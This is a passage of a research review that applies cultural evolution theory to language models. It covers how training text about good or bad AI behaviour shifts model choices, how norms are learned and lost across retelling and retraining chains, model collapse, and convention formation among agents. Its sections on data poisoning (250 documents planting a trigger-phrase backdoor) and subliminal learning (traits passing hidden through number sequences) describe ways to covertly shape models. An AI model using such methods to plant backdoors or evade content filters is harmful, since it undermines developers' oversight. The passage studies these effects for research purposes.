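In the "throughout" rows, the synthetic text made up about 1% of the corpus. Good examples cut the base model's rate from 45% to 9%, and most of the difference remained after post-training. They also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other questions that no documents had been written for. The same amount of bad examples had no effect on those questions.

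No rule that depends only on frequency can explain this asymmetry. The model without synthetic text chose the worse action about half the time, and text about good behaviour reduced this rate to 9%. The conformist formula implies that the same amount of text about bad behaviour should have raised it to about 89%, almost regardless of the exponent, but the actual rate was 51%. The rest of the corpus may have favoured the better action, since it contains plenty of disapproval of lying and grabbing power. The synthetic documents may also have done so, since those about good behaviour often described the AI considering the bad option and rejecting it.

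More synthetic text did not always have a larger effect. Models that received it throughout training saw eleven times as much as those that received it only in the last 9% of training, yet before post-training their behaviour had changed less. After post-training, the model trained on text about bad behaviour throughout behaved better than the one with no synthetic text. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model familiar with bad behaviour is easier to train out of it. But they trained only one model per condition, so differences between individual runs could account for some of these results.

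Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested timing more strictly. A language model wrote short first-person comments that judged passages of the corpus by a written set of principles, and the researchers inserted these comments into about a tenth of the documents. One model with 3 billion parameters read the comments throughout pretraining, and another read them only in the final stage. After identical post-training, both models responded to moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. The model that read the comments from the start chose the risky action 19 percentage points less often. It also ranked truthfulness and justice highest among its values, while the other model favoured learning and creativity.

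With smaller models and less text, the advantage of early exposure was only about 4 points, and it depended on post-training examples written in the same reflective voice as the comments. Late text therefore seems to change a base model more, but early text can have a more lasting effect if later training connects with it. Tice and colleagues' results after post-training are consistent with this, since good examples worked best when they had been present throughout.

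These experiments also suggest that a norm has to be about the right kind of agent to affect a model's behavior. Tice and colleagues' documents reported what AI systems do, so they were evidence of a descriptive norm for AI systems, the group to which the prompt assigned the model. The documents barely changed the model's scores on a general personality test. In Minder and colleagues' smaller models, third-person comments improved adherence to the principles very little, whereas comments in the assistant's own voice clearly improved it. Training on text about how people behave may therefore change what a model says about people more than it changes the model's own conduct.

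Much less text can have an effect after pretraining. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 documents that associated helpful AI with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of reasoning about animal welfare, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with similar content. The comparison is uneven because the documents supplied 27 times as many tokens, and the language model that wrote them also graded the test. The lead disappeared after the researchers trained both models further on 5,000 unrelated examples. A recently acquired norm can apparently fade without reinforcement, even when no text argues against it.

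### A constant number or a constant share

These experiments describe their doses as a share of the text or as a number of documents, and the two can lead to very different predictions for larger corpora. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number matters, rather than the share, for one kind of rare behaviour, writing nonsense after an unusual trigger phrase. This is the data-poisoning result that Gilestro cites. In models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, 250 documents were enough to teach the behaviour, but 100 were not. These 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

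Unbiased copying predicts the same behaviour in models of every size, because almost nothing except nonsense follows the trigger in the training data, however large the corpus. The threshold of between 100 and 250 documents would then be the number of examples a model needs to treat the trigger as a separate context. In a related test, a similar phrase did not set off the behaviour, so the models had learned a narrow context.

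A small number of documents might teach a model a minority norm, but only if the text makes clear whose norm it is. If 250 documents say that visitors to a certain monastery keep their shoes on, and none say otherwise, a model might learn the custom however large the corpus is. A norm for guests in general would still have to compete with the majority's. A model can therefore learn what a small community does without changing its general advice.

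Because a model's capacity is limited, it may fail to learn even a well-marked norm if too much of its training text is about other things. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up 20% of the training text, although it saw each one about 3,000 times. It began to improve steadily only above 30%. A larger model, trained on four times as many biographies, learned almost nothing from them at 30% but got 80% of the facts right at 40%.

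Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. A model does best to store the information that most reduces its error for the space it takes up, and a fact that rarely comes up reduces error very little. If the biographies make up too small a share of the training data, none of them are worth storing. The required share falls as models grow or as each fact comes up more often. Removing some of the biographies at random therefore helped the models learn more of them in total.

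The two findings are compatible because "write nonsense after this phrase" is one rule, whereas 320,000 biographies contain 1.6 million unrelated facts. Norms fall in between. "Take your shoes off" takes little capacity to store, but the customs of a thousand villages, with their exceptions, are more like the biographies. Gu and colleagues' result implies that a model with too little capacity would lose all such customs together. Random drift would remove them one at a time, starting with the rarest, and a conformist exponent would make them rarer without a sharp cut-off.

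### How developers weight sources

A developer who filters or repeats sources changes these shares before training begins. One filtering tool is a quality classifier, a program that scores web pages, often by how closely they resemble text the developer considers good. The developer then discards pages with low scores. In 2022, Suchin Gururangan and colleagues ran student newspapers from American high schools through the kind of filter used for OpenAI's GPT-3. The filter gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better educated and more urban areas, and its scores did not reflect factual accuracy.

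A filter that keeps more of one group's pages than another's can change how common a norm is in the corpus, even if it doesn't evaluate the norm. Suppose two groups write the same number of pages, and 70% of the first group's pages support a norm, compared with 30% of the second's. If the filter keeps 60% of the first group's pages and 20% of the second's, regardless of whether they support the norm, the share of pages supporting it rises from 50% to 60%.

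Filtering web data probably matters more than repeating famous reference works. Gu and colleagues report that more than 95% of the training tokens for OLMo 2, a recent family of open models, came from web data and less than 0.1% from Wikipedia. When an encyclopedia made up 5% of the corpus, including it four times raised a norm's share by five percentage points. At 0.1% of the corpus, the same repetition would raise it by only about a tenth of a point. Wikipedia could still have a large influence through the many web pages that repeat or paraphrase it.

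Developers can also give a source more weight by using it at the end of base-model training. Tice and colleagues' recipe, which follows common practice, began with 500 billion tokens of general web text and ended with 50 billion tokens, 24 billion of them from a higher-quality collection. Their experiment suggests that text used at this late stage has an outsized effect on the base model, so a source's share of the whole corpus can understate its influence.

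*Scaling Domain Data Repetition in LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that the best number of times to repeat a source depends strongly on how well a model can predict it. Models generally benefit from more repetitions of text that is easier to predict. A developer who followed this finding would give extra weight to formulaic sources, and to whatever norms they contain, regardless of whether anyone respects their authors.

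### Whether models learn whom to trust

The developer sets all of these weights. Prestige bias in the strict sense would require the model itself to learn more from some sources than others, even when it sees each equally often.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, showed that a model can do something close to this. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases and tuned a model on statements about which alias stood for whom. Each statement began with one of two random strings that labelled its source. The training data also included questions about the aliases, with answers that always agreed with one source and always contradicted the other.

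The researchers then trained the model on new statements about new aliases, this time without any questions or answers that could confirm them. In tests, the model relied more on the new statements from the source that had been right before. The difference was small, but it grew with the source's past reliability and with model size, and became noticeable at around a billion parameters.

However, when the researchers asked directly who an alias stood for, the model did better with statements carrying a label it had never seen than with those from the reliable source. They could not explain this, though the model did better with the reliable source when they combined the two rounds of training. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the model came to treat two sources differently, but weaker evidence that it came to trust the reliable one.

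This kind of learning is closer to copying successful people than copying prestigious ones, because the model had direct evidence of which source was right and no information about whom others deferred to. Norms, such as guests removing their shoes, usually can't be checked against a right answer in this way. But a source that states a norm can still help a model predict other text if many other writers agree with it. For norms, a model might therefore treat a source as reliable because others agree with it, which would be closer to prestige bias or conformity. None of these experiments tested this possibility.

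Models also favour some sources when they read conflicting claims in a prompt. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found that models ranked sources consistently, preferring claims from those with a reputation for credibility. The models' stated preferences differed considerably from their choices. Repetition also influenced their choices, and they needed special tuning to ignore it while keeping their ranking of sources. These preferences existed before the experiment, so the models must have picked them up in training. But the study tested how models use sources in a prompt, which may differ from how much they learn from those sources during training.

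Brazilek and Tidmarsh report that appeals to trusted institutions made their training documents about animals especially effective, but they give no separate figures for this. Those documents may also have differed in other ways, such as sounding more like the reference material that models already imitate.

The evidence for prestige bias itself is weak. Developers, not models, choose which data to filter or repeat. The experiment with aliases shows that models can weight sources by their track record, and the experiment with conflicting claims shows that they respond to reputation when reading. A direct test would use two invented authors who state opposite norms equally often. Other writers in the training data would praise or consult one of them without repeating that author's norm. If the model adopted the admired author's norm more often, the other writers' deference alone would have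 caused it.

### What supervised tuning and preference data each contribute

Post-training gives developers another chance to choose the demonstrators. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of four Llama and Qwen models at intervals during post-training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 topics, including immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified every answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

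Supervised tuning changed the answers quickly. On immigration, tuning a Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chatbots, raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points. The share was close to its peak after 9% of the training. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, left the share of neutral answers almost unchanged and raised the share of supportive ones by 15 points. Each model shifted toward the most common stance in its dataset. About 72% of the relevant examples in WildChat were neutral, and 67% of those in Alpaca were supportive. The datasets' creators wanted to teach models to follow instructions, but the models also learned the stances in the text.

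This looks like copying from a new and much smaller group of demonstrators. It may also explain why models' survey answers become less varied during supervised tuning. If most example answers take the same stance, a model can lose variety by copying them faithfully, even without a conformist bias.

Preference training with two standard datasets usually changed stances less. Bhatia and colleagues found that the preferred and rejected answers in these datasets mostly took the same position and differed in tone, length or style. If two stances earn the same reward, training does not change the odds of one relative to the other. Bhatia and colleagues call the resulting shifts minimal, but some were sizeable. Supportive answers on climate change rose by 20 points under PPO, a common algorithm that uses a reward model, and by 27 points under SimPO, which learns directly from pairs of answers.

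They then built a dataset of 9,453 prompts, each with one answer that supported a position and one that opposed it. When they labelled the supportive answers as preferred, support for immigration rose by 53 points under DPO, another algorithm that learns from pairs. It rose by 15 points under SimPO and did not change under PPO. When they labelled the opposing answers as preferred, DPO moved the model only part of the way towards opposition.

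We would expect a partial shift from an addition to the log-odds, since few of the model's answers opposed immigration to begin with. Consistent preferences should have had a large effect at the theoretical optimum, so the PPO result shows how far real training can fall short of it. Weakening the penalty for departing from the tuned model allowed larger changes.

When Dierking and colleagues tuned models on only one side of a disagreement, that side became the default even when the base model had leaned the other way. Either side could become the default, whereas Tice and colleagues found an asymmetry in their pretraining experiment. Consistent examples of how the assistant should answer apparently override a model's earlier leanings more than descriptions scattered through a corpus do.

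Bhatia and colleagues conclude that supervised tuning largely sets a model's values, whereas Minder and colleagues found that values from early pretraining still mattered after identical tuning. The results may differ because Bhatia and colleagues measured topics that appeared in their tuning data, while Minder and colleagues measured choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. Changing the share of safety examples in Minder and colleagues' post-training from 0% to 60% had little effect on those choices. A model will probably follow its tuning examples on the norms they address and otherwise rely on what it absorbed earlier.

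### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The answers in WildChat came from another language model, so tuning on them passes one model's stances to the next. Anyone who reads the data can see those stances, but in 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that readers cannot see, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure and tests when it works.

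The researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any output containing anything but three-digit numbers and separators. They then tune a "student" on the remaining sequences, without the cat instruction. The student may name cats far more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

None of the cultural learning rules so far predicts this, because they all assume that a learner copies variants that a demonstrator expresses, and none of the number sequences expresses a love of cats. One hypothesis is that a model's internal connections link unrelated tokens, so that making "cat" more likely also slightly changes which digits the teacher writes. A student that learns to reproduce those digits can then acquire the preference for cats.

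If so, the student needs the same internal connections as the teacher. Cloud and colleagues found that the trait did not pass between models built on different base models, and Nief and colleagues used copies of the same model as teacher and student in their main experiments. This requirement is met when a developer tunes one assistant on the answers of another built on the same base, but usually not when a developer pretrains a new base model from scratch on web text that includes older models' output.

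Nief and colleagues argue that the effect is fragile even then. It appeared when they used LoRA, a form of tuning that leaves the original model fixed and trains a small add-on, but not when they tuned the whole model. It was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size. It also depended on the wording around the question. A preference for wolves rose from 9% to 50% of answers when the test used the same opening instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the figure was 13%. Preferences for some animals, such as dolphins, did not transfer at all, and no preference transferred in the Llama model they tried.

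These results make it less likely that norms routinely spread this way, though they come mainly from two small open models. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, which they tuned through a commercial service whose method is not public. The preferences tested were also trivial, such as preferring wolves. A moral norm may be harder to pass on because it may conflict with everything else the model has learned.

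When the effect does occur, filtering by content fails because there is no relevant content to remove. A developer could delete every sentence about shoes and still pass on a preference about them. Nief and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schrodi and colleagues excluded from training only the tokens at which the teacher and the student made different predictions. The student no longer picked up the trait, which suggests a better filter. A developer could use it without knowing which trait to look for, but would need access to both models.

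## Chain experiments: passing text and training data from model to model

Subliminal learning passes a trait from one teacher model to one student. To study what happens over many rounds of transmission, researchers build two kinds of chains. In a retelling chain, a model rewrites a text, another copy of the same model rewrites the result, and so on, while the model itself never changes. In a retraining chain, each model writes thousands of texts and the next model trains on them.

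A retelling chain contains only one text at a time, so it can't test what the theory predicts about conformity to a majority or the loss of a minority. It can show cultural attraction, in which the same model pushes every text in the same direction. A retraining chain passes on a whole population of texts, whose proportions can change from one generation to the next.

### Retelling stories

Psychologists have used retelling chains since Frederic Bartlett's experiments on memory in the 1930s. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from five such experiments with people and gave them to the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. The prompt asked the model to shorten the story and allowed it to omit information. The researchers then fed each shortened story back with the same prompt, for three steps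 in all, and ran five chains per experiment. They had registered their predictions in advance, and in all five experiments the model tended to keep the same kinds of content as people do. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more of the favoured content survived.

| Favoured content | Compared with | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Fits gender stereotypes | Contradicts them | 6 |
| Negative events | Positive events | 12 |
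| Social information | Non-social information | 32 |
| Threats | Other negative or neutral statements | 52 |
| Negative, social or biologically counterintuitive details | Other details | 8 |

These are content biases, since the model kept some details because of their content. It also changed ambiguous details, mostly by making them negative. In one story, for example, a man "takes" an old woman's bag, which could mean that he is helping her or robbing her.

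Acerbi and Stubbersfield trace the biases to the training text, which people with the same biases wrote and passed on. But the model favoured stereotypical details from the first step of the chain, whereas people in the original experiment at first remembered the details that broke the stereotype better and favoured stereotypical ones only later. Most of the model's advantage in retaining social information came from gossip, such as a student's affair with a professor, which people had retained no better than other social information.

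The stereotype experiment comes closest to testing a norm, but its effect was the smallest of the five. Its story has a wife who cooks for her husband's boss and also goes out for drinks with friends. The cooking fits a descriptive norm about wives. Most of the experiments used a single story, so the favoured details may have survived for some other reason, such as being more important to the plot. Nearly all the change happened in the first step, so a single summary would have revealed the bias just as well.

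### Where longer chains settle

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, ran chains of 50 steps with six models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The models had to rephrase a text, take inspiration from it, or continue it. The researchers used 20 starting texts and ran five chains for each combination of model, task and starting text, for a total of 1,800 chains. After each step, they measured how toxic, positive, difficult and long the text was.

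They located an attractor by fitting a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial value. Suppose that texts starting at 0 end at 0.4, and texts starting at 1 end at 0.6. Running the chain again from those endpoints would give 0.48 and 0.52, and further runs would approach 0.5, the attractor's position. The attractor's strength is 1 minus the slope of the line. The slope here is 0.2, so the strength is 0.8. With a strength of 1, the final value doesn't depend on the initial one.

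Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor in this sense. The strongest was for toxicity, which fell quickly to almost zero. Attraction was also stronger when the task left the model more freedom, so continuing a text erased its original properties more thoroughly than rephrasing it did. Length moved in different directions in different models. Results after one step did not always predict later ones. When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model produced less toxic texts than Meta's Llama 3 8B after one step, but after nine steps the Llama texts were much less toxic.

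Chains can end far apart even when the attractor is strong in this sense, because the slope measures only how much a chain's end depends on its start. In two Llama models, positivity settled around two separate values, but fitting a straight line gives a single attractor, which may lie between them, where few texts end.

Base models had an attractor at low toxicity, in about the same place as post-trained models. Post-training strengthened the pull towards it, which makes low toxicity look like a norm that models apply to any text they receive, but the attractor may have other causes. Perez and colleagues suggest that developers had already removed abusive text from the training data. It may also be enough that most text isn't abusive, so a text that starts out abusive will probably become harmless as it changes.

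The direction of change also depends on the task. ChatGPT kept bad news when it had to shorten a story, whereas in the telephone game, continuing a text or taking inspiration from it led to more positive texts than rephrasing did. A model that continues a text adds its own details rather than choosing which ones to keep, as it must when shortening. Instructions can also create a pattern that looks like the model's own tendency. To check for this, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) repeats a telephone-game experiment with a condition that has no instructions about accuracy.

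A chain can also seem stable and then change again. In an earlier, preliminary study, Perez and colleagues followed one story through 50 retellings. The story changed in bursts separated by long stable periods. From the 14th retelling to the 41st, it stayed within one narrow range of stories, then left it. The word "magic" lasted through almost the whole chain, while "learn" soon disappeared.

Text can lose much of its content when models pass it on through pictures. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, had one model draw a picture from a description and another describe the picture, 100 times over. They started from 100 varied descriptions at each of seven temperatures. The 700 loops ended in what they call "visual elevator music", such as lighthouses in storms, gothic cathedrals and palatial rooms.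 One loop began with a prime minister trying to persuade the public to accept a fragile peace deal and ended with a luxurious red room. A picture can show a politician with papers, but it can hardly show that the deal is fragile or that anyone has a duty to keep it, so the next description can't include those things. A norm passed on this way would probably be lost in the first picture.

The convergence is visible in the pictures themselves, but the count of 12 motifs is less reliable, because the method divides any collection into groups and some of these groups are as broad as "natural landscapes and animals". The same motifs appeared at a temperature of 1.3, so low-temperature sampling of the descriptions can't explain the convergence. The choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, compared with 0.2% for the choice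 of image generator.

### Retelling values and expectations

*The Ghost in the Machine has an American accent* (Johnson, Panai and colleagues, 2022) examined values directly by asking OpenAI's GPT-3 to summarise texts from several countries. Each test was a single retelling, not a chain. Because more than 93% of GPT-3's training text was in English, the researchers expected the summaries to shift towards values dominant in the United States. GPT-3 summarised Australia's firearms law with a warning about lost liberties, and a speech by Angela Merkel in favour of admitting refugees as an argument for limiting immigration. Its summary of a United Nations text on women's reproductive choices leaned against abortion.

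These reversals are weak evidence of a pull towards the majority. The researchers chose texts that conflicted with dominant American opinion, ran each three to five times, and judged the results themselves. In a 2019 poll they cite, 47% of Americans considered protecting gun ownership more important than controlling it, so the firearms summary may have expressed a large minority's view. GPT-3 also made errors that don't match any majority's views. It described a passage by Simone de Beauvoir as a call to rape, and it lost every value in a speech by Malcolm X, an American. It preserved the messages of a speech by the founder of the #MeToo movement and an Indigenous manifesto from Colombia. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) includes a completely rewritten version of the study that re-examines the raw data and describes the evidence as exploratory in its title.

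A stronger test starts the same model from opposite positions. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) does this for an expectation that resembles a descriptive norm, which is how much people give back when someone trusts them with money. Chains that started from nine levels of trustworthiness, between 0.1 and 0.9, converged. The level they reached predicted the model's own behaviour when trusted better than an assumption that all levels are equally likely, but only slightly better than an expectation taken from experiments with people. Griffiths and Kalish proved this convergence for idealised learners, and here it occurs in a model that sees a few examples in its prompt.

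Opinions in conversation behave similarly. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave two copies of a model different opinions on a topic and had them discuss it. In every model except Grok, the two opinions moved closer together and typically ended near a point specific to the topic, often the opinion the model gave when it wasn't assigned one. DolphinMixtral sometimes ended up agreeing with the statement more than its unprompted opinion would suggest, however the researchers framed the statement, so a tendency to agree can also shift the endpoint.

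The values a model writes for itself may appear without a chain. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), models repeatedly rewrote their own instructions in each of 54 runs. Three values appeared across all the models and were already present in the first version. Later versions mostly added more contextual values, such as adaptability and care. Other values varied by model. Claude models and GPT-5.1 often wrote instructions to acknowledge uncertainty, while Grok and Gemini did so in only one run each. If models favor different values, a chain's endpoint will depend on which model does the rewriting.

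### Retraining and the debate about collapse

Researchers noticed that retraining could eliminate rare forms before the effect had a name. *Losing our Tail, Again* (Vanmassenhove, 2025) describes machine translation experiments from 2021 in which systems translated "president" into French as the masculine "président" far more often than the feminine "présidente". After repeated training on machine output, the feminine plural "présidentes" vanished altogether because it was rare, although it was still correct and useful.

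Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in 2023. Seddik and colleagues summarise that work as describing an early stage, in which unlikely content disappears, and a late stage, in which hardly any variety remains. Collapse happens partly because every training set is a finite sample and partly because a network may be unable to represent the true frequencies exactly. Shumailov and colleagues mathematically analysed a setting in which each generation learns only from the previous generation's output. Seddik and colleagues consider this setting an unlikely worst case.

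In 2024, Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues reported that developers can avoid collapse by keeping the original human text and all earlier synthetic text, and adding each generation's output to them. This also limits drift. Suppose the corpus starts with 100 human passages, 30 of which support a norm, and each model learns from the whole corpus and adds another 100 passages. The first addition makes up half of the new corpus, but the tenth makes up only an eleventh, so each generation's sampling error shifts the norm's share less than the one before. The errors add up to a limited total, and the share will typically stay within about four percentage points of 30%, however many generations follow. If each generation's output replaced the corpus instead, either the norm or its alternative would eventually disappear.

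Accumulation is less effective against a distortion that every generation repeats. If the same models sample at a temperature of 0.7, the norm falls to about 15% of the corpus after ten additions and about 4% after a hundred. This decline is far slower than with full replacement, where the norm is practically gone by the ninth generation, but only a continuing supply of new human text gives the norm a stable share above zero. Both calculations are the author's own and assume a single context with two competing norms.

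The current theoretical debate is largely about how good that supply has to be. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, models trained on a growing mixture of real and synthetic data converge to the distribution of the real data. If the real data are a biased sample, the models converge to the biased distribution just as fast. So if 30% of people hold a norm but 45% of new human text supports it, models that avoid collapse would preserve the 45%. By contrast, Guo and colleagues cite work by Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues in which even a small fraction of synthetic data causes collapse. They also cite a count of eight different definitions of "collapse". Some of the disagreement is probably about definitions, since accumulating data can prevent a runaway loss of variety and still leave a lasting shift.

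Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, measured such shifts while keeping old data and adding new human text. In each of 20 generations, they tuned one of four small base models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, on 4,000 posts drawn from the accumulated pool. They then added the model's posts and new human posts to the pool. For a large set of tweets, quality and variety hardly changed when a sixteenth of each addition was synthetic. The losses grew as the synthetic share rose to an eighth and a quarter, then levelled off at a share of about a half.

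Results differed for other data. One collection of Reddit posts lost both quality and variety, while tweets by US senators lost little of either. To find out why, Kovač and colleagues divided four of the datasets into 800 groups of similar texts and ran two chains on each. Losses were larger where the wording varied more, and smaller where the meanings varied more or the quality was higher. When a model learned from Wikipedia, Reddit and Twitter together, the changes in each site's text depended mostly on that site's own data, and only 3 of the 21 significant effects crossed from one site to another. A norm might therefore survive in the models' encyclopedia articles but fade from their social media posts.

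### Ten generations of grammar

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of cultural evolution theory in retraining. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 and Mistral's first model, each with about 7 billion parameters, in chains of ten generations with five repetitions. They trained each generation on 50,000 passages written by the previous one, always starting from the original base model, so only the text carried changes forward. This matches the theory, in which every new learner has the same prior.

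They made five predictions. Rare constructions should disappear before common ones, along a curve like the one for human learners. Irregular word forms should give way to regular ones. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, should disappear before basic sentence patterns. The distribution of words should narrow. Finally, the structure of the language should become more systematic at first, then less so.

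They think only the last of these clearly separates the theory from plain statistical loss. If models simply lose whatever is rare, structure should deteriorate from the start. In cultural evolution theory, by contrast, language is under pressure both to be easy to learn and to communicate. Learners favour systematic patterns, which at first improves the structure, but if nobody needs to be understood, simplification continues until it destroys useful distinctions. People in laboratory chains produced well-structured languages only when they had to both learn a language and communicate with it.

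The researchers measured structure by checking whether sentences with similar meanings also have similar forms. For example, two sentences about giving have similar forms if both name the giver, the gift and the recipient in the same order. A higher score means a closer match between meaning and form. Some chains kept every passage, and others kept a random 70%. In a third condition, a larger model tested whether a reader could answer questions from each passage, whether the passage was coherent, and whether a summary preserved its meaning, then kept the 70% that did best. The table gives the scores for LLaMA-2.

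| Chain | Start | Generation 3 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| No filter, perfectly regular starting text | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Random 70% | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Best 70% by task success | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.48 |

Structure rose and then fell, as predicted, and only the task filter preserved it. Mistral showed the same pattern. Accuracy on a separate test, in which the models had to work out the logical form of unfamiliar sentences, also rose from 34% to 39% and then fell to 21%.

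The perfectly regular starting text was meant to rule out a simpler explanation, that early generations merely clean up messy human writing. Structure rose by only 0.02 in that chain, compared with 0.06 for ordinary text, so cleaning up could account for most of the rise. Random selection shows that a smaller sample isn't enough to preserve structure, but the experiment had no filter that selected for something unrelated to communication, such as politeness. The task filter also relied on the judgement of a larger model that had learned from human text. Any informed selection for well-formed passages might have worked, whether or not the passages communicated anything.

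The shift from irregular to regular forms may be more informative about norms, although Guo and colleagues treat this prediction as merely confirmatory. In English, regular forms rose from 62% to 87% of the verb forms they tracked. "Wrung" became "wringed" by the third generation, and by the tenth some passages contained "goed". In ordinary English, "wrung" and "went" are far more common than these regular forms. Conformity would have increased that lead, and random loss would usually have removed the rarer forms. A minority form can displace a majority form only if something favours it for its own sake, here the learner's preference for the regular pattern.

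Temperature doesn't explain the shift either, since regular forms still reached 81% when the models sampled at a temperature of 1. The result is surprising enough to need replication, because each generation started from a base model that had been trained on a great many examples of "went". If it holds, a chain of models can replace a majority variant with a rare one, as the theory of convergence to the learner's own bias predicts.

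Rare constructions lost more of their variety than common ones. After ten generations, the rarest quarter had kept 32% of its original entropy, a measure of variety, while the most common quarter had kept 88%. Software finds rare constructions less reliably, but correcting for this raises the 32% only to about 39%.

It is less clear whether the kind of construction matters apart from its frequency. Context-dependent constructions survived for 4.2 generations on average and basic sentence patterns for 8.7. Guo and colleagues argue that ordinary collapse can't explain this order because it predicts uniform loss. But ordinary sampling removes rare constructions first, and they report a correlation of 0.73 between a construction's frequency and how long it survived. Rhetorical questions may have disappeared early because they are rare rather than because they depend on context.

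The researchers' claim about word frequencies also needs different evidence. They interpret a fall in the distribution's exponent from 1.07 to 0.82 as narrowing, but a smaller exponent means a flatter distribution, in which rarer words are relatively more frequent. The drop in vocabulary size from about 28,400 words to 14,200 supports their conclusion better.

### From grammar to norms

Few retraining experiments measure opinions, and moral positions have received even less attention. Most of the evidence concerns grammar, vocabulary and general quality.

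Kovač and colleagues ran chains that started with US senators' tweets, in five mixtures from entirely left-wing to entirely right-wing. They had a larger language model rate the political lean of what each generation wrote. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing chains both became more moderate. Moderately left-wing chains moved further left, while moderately right-wing ones crossed over to the left.

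The researchers describe these as three regimes, but one pull towards a point slightly left of centre would produce them all. As an illustration, suppose the scale runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right), and a chain's final position is −0.1 plus 0.4 times its initial one. A chain that starts at −0.8 ends at −0.42 and one that starts at +0.8 ends at +0.22, so both become more moderate. Chains that start near the centre move left, from −0.1 to −0.14 and from +0.1 to −0.06. We would expect this pattern if the models' own leanings govern the chain. If the chains had amplified the majority side, the left-wing and right-wing mixtures would have moved apart.

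Conformity could still be affecting individual tweets. Neutral tweets became more common, extreme ones became rarer, and milder partisan tweets kept about the same share. Favouring the most common type of tweet would also produce this pattern if neutral tweets were already the most common. Small models may also write blandly because they have lost the details that made a tweet partisan, so a bland tweet about taxes isn't evidence that a model has adopted a moderate view on taxes.

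Retraining can also amplify an existing bias, as *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) reports for models trained on synthetic biographies. The original, human-written biographies cover 28 professions, and researchers often use them to study gender bias in programs that classify people by occupation. Stereotypes about who does which job could contribute to such a bias, although the bias isn't itself a norm.

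Models should lose rare norms as they lose rare grammatical constructions, because sampling affects rare text the same way whatever it means. The rates of loss probably differ, because a construction disappears once models stop using one particular form, while a norm can be expressed in many forms. For example, a model that no longer produces rhetorical questions could still recommend keeping one's shoes on by using other kinds of sentences.

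Regularisation is harder to apply to norms. Thousands of English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and that shared pattern favours "wringed" over "wrung". A norm with an exception, such as "shoes off, except at parties", may face pressure from simpler rules, but probably not from thousands of similar ones. A filter like the one that preserved grammar would also do little to preserve a minority norm, because a passage can be just as clear and coherent whichever norm it supports.

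These experiments also differ from the way developers make new models. Kovač and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tuned existing base models, which had already been trained on a great deal of human text. Every generation therefore started with the same knowledge of human norms, which could pull its output back toward those norms however far the chain's text had moved. A new model pretrained on a corpus full of synthetic text starts without that knowledge, so its initial leanings should matter less and the proportions in the corpus should matter more.

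## Group experiments: conventions and minorities among interacting models

Models in a group reply to one another, unlike models in a retelling chain, and each reply becomes part of what the others learn from. Their weights stay fixed, so whatever an agent (a model that acts repeatedly in some setting) learns from the others is stored in its prompt or in a shared document, and is lost when that text is gone. But unlike a model in pretraining, these agents have peers to adjust to.

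### A game about names

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), groups of 24 copies of one model played the naming game, a standard test of how conventions form. A program repeatedly paired two agents at random, and each picked one of ten letters without knowing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five games but didn't mention a group, so nothing encouraged an agent to seek wider agreement.

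The groups still reached agreement. With Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, every agent in a group was using the same letter by about round 15, where a round is enough games for each agent to play once or twice. Groups using the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing among 26 letters also reached agreement.

At first the agents come close to unbiased copying. After one game, Llama 3.1 keeps its letter 99% of the time if it matched its partner's and switches 97% of the time if it didn't. With only two letters to choose from, an agent therefore nearly always plays whatever its last partner played. That rule alone would hardly ever lead to agreement, because two mismatched agents who both switch just swap letters.

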